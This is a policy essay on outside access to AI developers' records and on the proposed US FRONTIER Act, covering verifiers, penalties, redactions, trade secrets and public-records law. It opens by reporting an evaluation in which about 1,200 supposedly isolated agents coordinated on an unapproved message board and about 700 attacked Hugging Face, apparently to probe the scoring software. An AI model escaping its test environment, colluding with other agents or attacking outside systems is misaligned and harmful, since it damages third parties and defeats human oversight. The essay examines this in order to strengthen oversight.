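The best recent example of outsiders reading a developer's records is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation, which means using software flaws to break into systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. On August 26, OpenAI published a report, as did METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

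METR's report covers the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so OpenAI must have given it records of what the agents wrote as well as what they did. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring software worked, and less to steal the answers.

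Nobody could have learned this by testing the model's outputs. Hugging Face's logs might have shown the intrusion, but not the message board or the roughly 500 agents that stayed out. A regulator would particularly want to know about those agents, because whatever kept them out might work on the others.

METR called its work a "brief independent investigation" in the title and hedged its conclusion about motive. A model's written reasoning does not always show what led to its behaviour, so even complete records might not settle the question of motive. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the records and had no legal power to demand them. Hugging Face could confirm the part of the attack that reached its servers, but outsiders had no separate source for what had happened in OpenAI's other test runs. The reports came out 36 days after OpenAI took responsibility.

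### The FRONTIER Act

A US bill would make this kind of access compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. The bill developed from their draft Great American AI Act and has three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

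| Tier | Which companies | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and summaries of risk from internal use every three months |
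| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

The top tier would probably contain about five companies. A company must pass both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned nothing would remain in the lowest tier. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

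The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. It would be a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

A very large developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else the verifier reasonably needs. The company could impose only narrow security rules to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The verifier would send the report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. This would be a big improvement on METR's report on Anthropic, which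 Anthropic had the right to redact.

The company would have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding or after a critical safety incident. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

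The bill defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would loss of control of a model. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that leave a test and attack another company would probably qualify. The bill's reporting deadline would not have sped up the Hugging Face disclosure, because OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. The deadline would have mattered much more for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported to Australia about four weeks after recording it.

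**Penalties.** The maximum penalty for breaching the reporting, audit and verification duties is generally $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that kept its verifier out for six months could owe about $180 million. A company that defied an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model could owe up to $10 million a day. Unlike the state laws, the bill would also allow fines for small frontier developers that fail to report incidents. Its penalties for companies' false statements would cover only the public reports on new models, large developers' registration statements, and the reports that the largest companies must send the Under Secretary after each assessment. For other submissions, such as incident reports, the government would have to rely on the general federal law against lying to it.

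The government would see fairly little raw material. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted assessments and their supporting documents, but could not demand a company's logs directly or test a model. To find out how many agents had left their test environments that year, the government could order an assessment that covered the question. It could also add questions, by regulation, to the incident reports and to the reports that companies file after each assessment. This power is the bill's closest equivalent to the EU's power to request information.

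There is a good case for this design because the verifier's staff can be better paid and more specialised than civil servants, and the most sensitive records can stay on the company's premises instead of a government server. However, the government will find it hard to check the verifier. The bill requires companies to keep only the assessments and their supporting documents, for five years. A log that the verifier never asked for would not be among those documents, so the company could delete it.

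### What the verifier would have to judge

The verifier would have to decide whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model's benefits are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, a verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 calculates an expected cost of $50 billion and passes the company. A verifier who puts the chance at three in 1,000 calculates $150 billion and fails it. The company's records cannot show which of two such close estimates is right, so the most important judgement would also be the hardest to check.

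The records would be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run and whether its monitors were on. The Under Secretary will write minimum requirements for assessments and could make verifiers answer a standard list of such questions. Otherwise each verifier would propose its own measures, and nobody could compare results across companies.

The bill covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines much as the state laws do. A verifier would therefore have little reason to ask how often a chatbot fails teenagers in crisis, even with access to logs that contain the answer. Industry proposals have mostly had the same focus and may therefore miss harms to civil rights, according to a September paper by the Center for Democracy and Technology, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company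 Behavior* (2026). The bill would still let states protect minors from chatbots, so California could keep collecting its yearly count of crisis referrals.

The bill also leaves gaps for whistleblowers. Any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect an employee who did so from dismissal. It also provides no such channel for reporting that a company had misled its verifier. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft included whistleblower protections.

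### Illinois's audits and the voluntary pledges

Illinois has enacted a law requiring yearly audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop the state from enforcing that requirement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the Act was meant to displace.

The timing could leave a gap between state and federal oversight. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the states would immediately lose their powers over incident reports and audits. The federal government would have until late December 2027 to set up a channel for incident reports, and the first federal audits would not be due until July 2028. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, includes a statement from AVERI asking Congress to keep the state laws in force until the federal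 replacements are ready.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is unenforceable, so a company that dropped its auditor would face bad publicity and perhaps new legislation, but no fine.

Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can notice problems between audits and ask staff what a confusing record means. The company still chooses the evaluators, can end the arrangement and, unless it agrees otherwise, can decide what they publish. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology,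 who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act would supply some of those tools by requiring a company to answer its verifier's findings and letting the government suspend a model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, as under the voluntary pledges, developers would choose their own auditors. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said his state was working out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

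The conflict of interest would be severe in a market this small. Suppose three verifiers share five very large developers, and one verifier has two clients that pay the same fee. If it criticises one client harshly and that client leaves, the verifier loses half its income. The bill doesn't restrict when or why a company can change verifiers, though the Under Secretary could add such a rule.

Under the bill, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. For the yearly audits, neither the verifier nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other or tie payment to the result. The Under Secretary could have a second verifier repeat the first one's work. A verifier could also lose its licence if it failed to report that a model it assessed was inadequately protected, which gives it a reason to report doubts and perhaps to report too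 many.

A verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few firms would risk a claim for billions of dollars, and few insurers would cover them. But the immunity removes the threat of lawsuits that makes auditors careful in other industries, so the licence has to be the main thing that keeps verifiers careful.

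Alternatively, the government could assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. That would replace the commercial pressure with political pressure, which the reports about CAISSI suggest is a real concern. Randomly assigning licensed verifiers for a fixed term and a fixed fee would reduce both pressures.

### Are there enough auditors?

Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of auditors because many people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a developer or been paid by one. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

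Auditors also lack agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, warned that the third-party audits in that plan relied on methods that do not yet exist. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants lawmakers to first define what an audit would measure, and suggests using established standards bodies. He has a good point about judgements of catastrophic risk, but it is weaker for rates such as failures in crisis conversations, because auditors already know how to draw a sample and check a calculation.

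Supporters of the bill expect demand for verifiers to create a supply of them. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are.

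The duty to hire a verifier would begin one year after the government had licensed one with room for a client, and would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the bill passed on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of that year. If the first licence took another six months, companies would have until mid-2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2029.

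The government would need staff to license the verifiers and read their reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill's only basis for the office of the Under Secretary is a single line in its definitions. The bill lets the office charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

### The bill's prospects

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and was still there in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had pushed for a committee vote that month, with new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

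Trahan's office published a new summary on November 19 that would change the bill's central bargain by having it override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which would bring in data on AI use inside the laboratory.

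The change makes the bill better for states but less attractive to companies, many of which want one national standard. OpenAI backed the bill in its original form. It is also unclear who would decide whether a state law protects people better. If a state law had a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, both sides could claim to have the stronger law.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the new House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

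Several other House plans would check companies differently. Gottheimer's bill would have the National Security Agency review models directly, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let stronger state laws stand. The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Republican Morgan Luttrell, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could recommend changes but not enforce them.

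Purser sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, didn't expect one that soon either. If Fiefia and Butler are right, Illinois will probably start its yearly audits before any federal verifier has a licence.

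## Trade secrets, public records and publication

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would see a developer's unredacted records, but the public would see only what the company or the government released. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this data private, and the law gives them several ways to do so. A legislature should decide what to publish before it collects the data, because a promise of secrecy can be expensive to withdraw.

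### What developers and the public stand to lose

A developer that reveals its methods saves its rivals work. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is suing to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The company argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If a developer tried 50 sources of data and found that only three improved its model, a list of those three would let a rival skip the other 47.

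Publishing details of safeguards helps attackers. If a developer published that its filter caught 98% of requests for malware in English but only 70% in Swahili, attackers would write their requests in Swahili. Publishing only the overall rate would help them much less.

If a developer publicly reported that its hospital business had jumped from 4% to 12% of use, competitors would know where to send their salespeople. Such market data loses its value quickly, so a regulator could publish the same figure a year later and do little harm.

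A company can also lose customers because a published figure shows that its chatbot is more dangerous than a rival's. It will resist publication for that reason too, but the purpose of publishing the figure is to inform customers.

When training data is kept secret, the public loses the chance to find problems that neither the company nor the regulator has noticed. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), two lawyers who oppose xAI's lawsuit, give the example of a widely used set of training images that contained child sexual abuse material, which outside researchers discovered because they could inspect the dataset. A group of AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that inflate a model's scores, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold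 California AI transparency Law* (2026).

Secrecy also protects regulators from criticism. If an agency received figures showing that a chatbot's failure rate had doubled and did nothing for a year, nobody outside the agency and the company would know.

### When publication takes a company's property

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) is the leading decision on whether the government takes a company's property when it publishes or uses the company's data. Pesticide makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they can sell a product. Monsanto objected to the EPA publishing its data and using the data to assess rivals' products. It argued that the government had taken its property, which the Fifth Amendment forbids without fair compensation.

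The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and therefore on what the statute promised at that time. The Court divided the data into three periods.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law promised | Could the EPA's use or publication be a taking? |
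|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Publication of health and safety results, and use by rivals on set terms | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway to get permission to sell its products. In the middle period, the government had given an explicit assurance, so the law professor's question became how much the government should pay. Boyd wrote in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the government owes compensation when it appropriates data after such an assurance. The Court did not forbid the EPA to use the data, and Monsanto would have no claim if arbitration under the pesticide law paid it enough.

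California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. If it repealed the exemption in 2029 and published every report filed since 2026, developers could seek compensation for any trade secrets in the old reports, but they would have a much weaker claim for reports filed after the repeal. A legislature that may want to publish incident reports after two years should therefore say so in the original law.

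*Monsanto* also helps regulators who want to publish rates of harm. In a footnote, the Court explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. If published data reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the government has not taken a trade secret. By this reasoning, OpenAI could not claim compensation for subscribers who left because a regulator reported that ChatGPT failed 10% of people in crisis. It might have a claim if the regulator published the classifier that finds those people.

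Similarly, the pesticide law now lets the EPA release the results of safety tests but generally not a company's manufacturing process. Anyone who asks for the results must affirm that they are not acting for a multinational pesticide maker. An AI law could borrow both rules, though a rival could easily find someone to ask on its behalf.

### Public-records requests

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data without legal authority. The official can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A statute that orders an agency to publish a figure provides that authority and removes the risk, but without one a cautious official will refuse to publish.

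Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information". According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, courts for decades usually treated information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

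The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the yearly total each grocery store received through food stamps. An appeals court ruled for the newspaper in *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (Justia, 2018). It found that these totals revealed too little about profits, prices or market share to harm anyone, and that the claim of harm was speculative.

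The Supreme Court reversed this ruling by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The dissenting justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

Suppose a federal agency obtained the starting rate that OpenAI left out of its figures on conversations about suicide, and a journalist requested it. Under the old test, OpenAI would have had to explain how a rival could use the number against it, which would be difficult. Under the new one, the agency could point out that OpenAI keeps the number private and that the agency promised to keep it confidential. Agencies can therefore create much of the secrecy by promising confidentiality.

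The exemption still has two limits. First, a 2016 amendment lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that this harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. The ruling restores part of the old test, at least in that court's region. Second, the exemption covers only information obtained from someone outside the government. If CAISI tested a chatbot itself, the company would find it harder to keep that score secret than one it had submitted, unless the score revealed other information the company had provided.

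### Public statements and the First Amendment

A law that orders a company to publish something also has to respect the company's freedom of speech. American courts apply three main tests. Strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, requires a compelling state interest and a narrowly tailored law. Intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), covers factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services.

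The main warning for legislators is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. The attorney general would publish the reports. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies state positions on controversial subjects instead of facts about a product. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

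Even a count can therefore involve judgment, because a company has to decide what "disinformation" is before it can report how many posts contained it. A law that required chatbot companies to count "harmful" replies would have the same weakness. The companies would have less to object to if the law required them to count replies that described a method of suicide, using a definition that clinicians had written.

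xAI brought its case against the training-data law, AB 2013, on December 29, 2025. The law requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, such as the sources of the data, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that it covers releases since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. xAI posted a short summary the day after it sued, arguing that full compliance would require much more.

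On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unusual, and its complaint admitted that many companies' data overlaps. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance destroys secrets.

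Bernal found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it helps customers compare AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He did not decide whether the state could have achieved its aim by asking for less. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but needed to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Popular AI notes that one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a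 ruling against xAI would not end its lawsuit.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could reach well beyond training data and threaten the laws of California, New York and Illinois that require developers to publish safety information. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds for lawsuits that delay new rules. A narrower ruling, based on trade secrets or vague wording, would do less damage to other laws.

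AB 2013 also involves a trade-off, because the more useful a developer's training-data summary must be, the stronger xAI's trade-secret claim against the law. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), by the lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj, argues that the claim becomes much weaker if California accepts general summaries like those OpenAI and Anthropic have posted. But a summary that refers to "public internet data" does not show whether a model was trained on the questions of a particular test.

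### Why reporting to a regulator is easier to defend

A confidential report to a regulator avoids most of these problems. The information stays secret from rivals, so it remains a trade secret, and the company doesn't have to address its customers in words the state has chosen. Sokhansanj describes confidential reporting and permission to redact trade secrets as a "safety valve" that reduces the legal risk.

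Relying on a 2025 decision that upheld Oregon's law on reporting drug prices, Judge Bernal distinguished direct disclosure to the public from reporting to the government, and treated AB 2013 as direct disclosure. Laws requiring direct disclosure generally face strict scrutiny unless the disclosures count as commercial speech.

A reporting requirement may violate the First Amendment even if the reports are kept confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful content, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. Although the assessments were confidential, the court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses write opinions about harm to children and take steps to reduce it. Asking a developer to explain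 how its chatbot might damage teenagers' wellbeing would be a similar requirement, whereas asking how many of 1,000 sampled replies met a written definition would be a request for fact rather than opinion.

This favours having companies report defined numbers to the regulator, which then publishes them in a table with its own explanation. The publication is then the government's own speech. Companies could still argue, as X did, that the definitions are controversial, which is another reason to start with the severe failures.

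### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and the public interest in security and effective investigations. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against intrusion, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Authorities may still issue warnings, and the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive apply, such as the one for whistleblowers who expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

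The deletion rule protects companies but could make it harder to track a rate over time. If the AI Office deleted the conversations behind a 2026 failure rate and changed the definition of failure in 2028, it could not recalculate the 2026 rate under the new definition. It could reasonably argue that it still needs the conversations for comparison, but companies might disagree.

Article 78 does not stop people from requesting documents. Under a 2001 regulation on public access, EU institutions must refuse a request if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The US exemption for business information has no such exception. A journalist who requested OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the AI Office's questions could therefore argue that the public interest outweighs the companies' commercial interests.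 The Commission would probably refuse while it was investigating, because EU courts have let it presume that files in ongoing competition cases should stay confidential.

Companies can't rely on general claims of harm in the EU either. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release a drug company's clinical study report because the company had not explained specifically how particular passages would harm it. Judge Bernal made nearly the same criticism of xAI.

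### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to write confidentiality rules. The details here come from the July 22, 2026 text on the U.S. House of Representatives website, and Trahan's revised version may change them.

Under section 4, a developer may remove information from anything it publishes in order to protect

- a trade secret, its risk-prevention mechanisms or its cybersecurity,
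- public safety or national security, or
- its compliance with other laws.

Section 5, which governs the verifiers' reports on the largest developers, has a similar list of permitted redactions and adds personal information. Unlike Section 4, it allows a redaction only "to the extent reasonably necessary".

"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is the most troubling ground for redaction in both lists. A verifier's report is largely about whether a company's mechanisms work, so the company could justify removing most of the report's important findings. The requirement that redactions be reasonably necessary helps, but someone has to apply it to each page.

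The company must describe what it has removed and give a reason. A reader could judge whether the reason makes sense if the company wrote "We removed two pages of examples that got past our malware filter, because attackers could copy them," but not if it wrote only "We removed confidential material." The Under Secretary may write standards for these justifications but doesn't have to.

A company has 30 days after receiving a verifier's report to publish a redacted version. If officials such as the US attorney general think a redaction goes too far, they can ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The bill sets no deadline for restoring improperly redacted text. But it requires the company to publish a version that follows the redaction rules, so the bill's daily fines would give the company a strong reason to act quickly.

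Only the Under Secretary, the attorney general and state attorneys general who have opted into the system can request this review. A researcher or journalist who suspected that a company was hiding a bad result would have to persuade one of them to request it. The review doesn't cover the yearly audits of large developers or the public reports on new models.

The bill is inconsistent about whether officials can read the audits in full.

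| Document | Public | Under Secretary | US attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's report on a very large developer | Redacted | Unredacted | Unredacted on request, under section 5(n) |
| Yearly audit of a large developer | Redacted | Redacted under section 4(c)(5), but unredacted under section 4(f)(2)(C) | Redacted |
| Public report on a new model | Redacted | Unredacted, under section 4(f)(2)(C) | Redacted |

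Section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general access on request to the audit report, but with the company's redactions. Section 4(f)(2)(C) requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The audit report is such a publication, so the Under Secretary should receive the whole text. A company could argue that the specific rule on audits overrides the general one. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only the redacted audit report, which helps that argument.

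This matters most for developers below the top tier, which would have an auditor but no verifier. The attorney general, who would have to sue a company for breaking its framework, could receive a report from which the company had removed the evidence. The attorney general could ask the Under Secretary for a complete copy or get the evidence through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. Congress could fix this by amending section 4(c)(5) to require an unredacted copy.

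### Exemptions from public-records laws

The FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act if companies or verifiers give them to the Under Secretary under section 5. The exemption does not cover materials under section 4, which include incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and complete copies of redacted publications.

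Those documents would depend on the ordinary exemption for business information. The bill makes the reporting channels confidential and limits access to staff with a specific need to know, which looks like the assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court discussed in *Argus Leader*. But a report that an agent broke into a hospital's network may contain facts that are not commercial information. The government would have to sort through each report and might make mistakes.

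The exemption has two other gaps. A 2009 law requires any new statute that creates an exemption to cite the paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act that permits it, but the bill cites only the act's section number. A court might still enforce the exemption because its wording is clear, but a requester could argue that it is invalid. The exemption also doesn't mention state public-records laws, even though state attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports. A state's copy might therefore be easier to obtain than the federal one.

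California's SB 53 is clearer. Under it, the state's public-records law does not cover developers' incident reports, their summaries of risk from using their models internally, or employees' reports. The legislature reasoned that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. Officials who share incident reports with other agencies must consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

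SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish on grounds similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. Developers must describe and justify what they remove and keep the removed text for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state. California officials would therefore have to open an investigation to see text that the Under Secretary would receive automatically under the FRONTIER Act.

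California's exemption has no end date. This makes sense for a report on a flaw the company hasn't fixed, but not for one it fixed four years ago. A better rule would release each report after two or three years unless the company could show that specific passages were still dangerous or valuable. As *Monsanto* suggests, the legislature should adopt that rule before many more reports arrive.

### Hidden device reports and stolen company filings

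Two cases from other industries show what can go wrong when an agency keeps data secret and when it fails to keep data secret.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a searchable database. From the late 1990s, to save effort for companies and itself, it also let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries, which it did not put in the database. In March 2019, Christina Jewett, a journalist at Kaiser Health News, revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016.

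Surgical staplers were among the devices. In 2016 the FDA received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions through the other channel, while the public database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, less than 1% of the total. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million old incident reports. It later tightened its rules on staplers.

The surgeon was worse off than if there had been no database, because 84 reports looked like evidence that staplers rarely failed. Nobody needed to prove that the summaries contained trade secrets, because the FDA had chosen a form of reporting that it didn't publish. People could in principle request the summaries, but they first had to know that the summaries existed. A regulator that keeps detailed reports confidential should at least publish how many it holds, by product and by kind of harm.

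Companies file their financial reports through an electronic system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and some submit test versions first to check the formatting. In 2016 hackers used a software flaw to steal test filings that contained unpublished results. According to charges the SEC brought in 2019, traders used these results to buy and sell shares before 157 companies announced their earnings, and made at least $4.1 million.

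The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but didn't tell the public about the intrusion until September 2017. Its chairman said the agency had learned only the previous month that traders might have profited from it. An agency that requires others to report incidents quickly should have to meet the same deadline.

The theft was profitable even though the companies were going to publish the stolen results, often within days. Data on AI safeguards would stay sensitive for much longer. A list of prompts that defeat a model's protections against helping with biological weapons would remain dangerous until every developer with the same weakness had fixed it. A stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled.

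The stapler reports were counts of failures, which could have been public all along. The SEC was holding a small amount of very valuable information in a system that outsiders could reach. A regulator should therefore publish most counts and rates, and leave the most dangerous details with the company, where the regulator's staff or an auditor can inspect them. The FRONTIER Act would go partly in this direction by letting a company require auditors to read records on its premises. It would also make the Under Secretary set up a secure way to submit verifiers' reports.

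### Who could see each kind of data

An authority could let vetted researchers study unpublished data, giving them more access than the public but less than an auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets researchers apply to study data from the largest platforms and search engines if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and will make their results freely available. A platform can ask the authority to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The AI Act has no equivalent for AI models.

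The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers work with confidential business records in secure facilities, and staff check the results before researchers can take them out. A researcher who reveals protected data can go to prison for up to five years. A similar facility for AI could let researchers compare failure rates across companies, which no single company's auditor can do.

Vetting has its own risks. The system adds little if the authority approves only researchers who agree with it, or if a company can delay every application. Some researchers will also want jobs at the companies they study. Publishing a list of approved and rejected applications, with reasons, would make favouritism easier to notice.

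The table shows one possible way to divide access to the seven categories of data. No current law grants all of this access. The table leaves out personal data in chat logs, which needs separate protection.

| Category | Public | Vetted researcher | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scale and inputs | Whether a model passes the legal threshold, and the broad types of data | Approximate computation and data sources, after a delay | Full records of training and computing | Total computation for each run, and more detail on request |
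| Evaluation results | Scores and error margins for consumer safety, and a general conclusion on dangerous capabilities | Test methods and every run for consumer safety | Every run, including unpublished ones | All results, with the most dangerous details on the company's premises |
| Safeguard performance | Overall miss and false alarm rates | Rates by type of harm, once the company has fixed known weaknesses | Individual failures and the records behind the rates | Rates by type of harm, and individual failures when investigating |
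| Usage by task, sector and user group | Totals, several months late | Detailed tables that identify no users or customers | Records needed to recalculate the totals | Current totals, every month |
| Effects on users | Rates of severe failures for each large product | Results of experiments, in a secure facility | Samples and clinicians' grades | Rates, classifier error rates and results of experiments |
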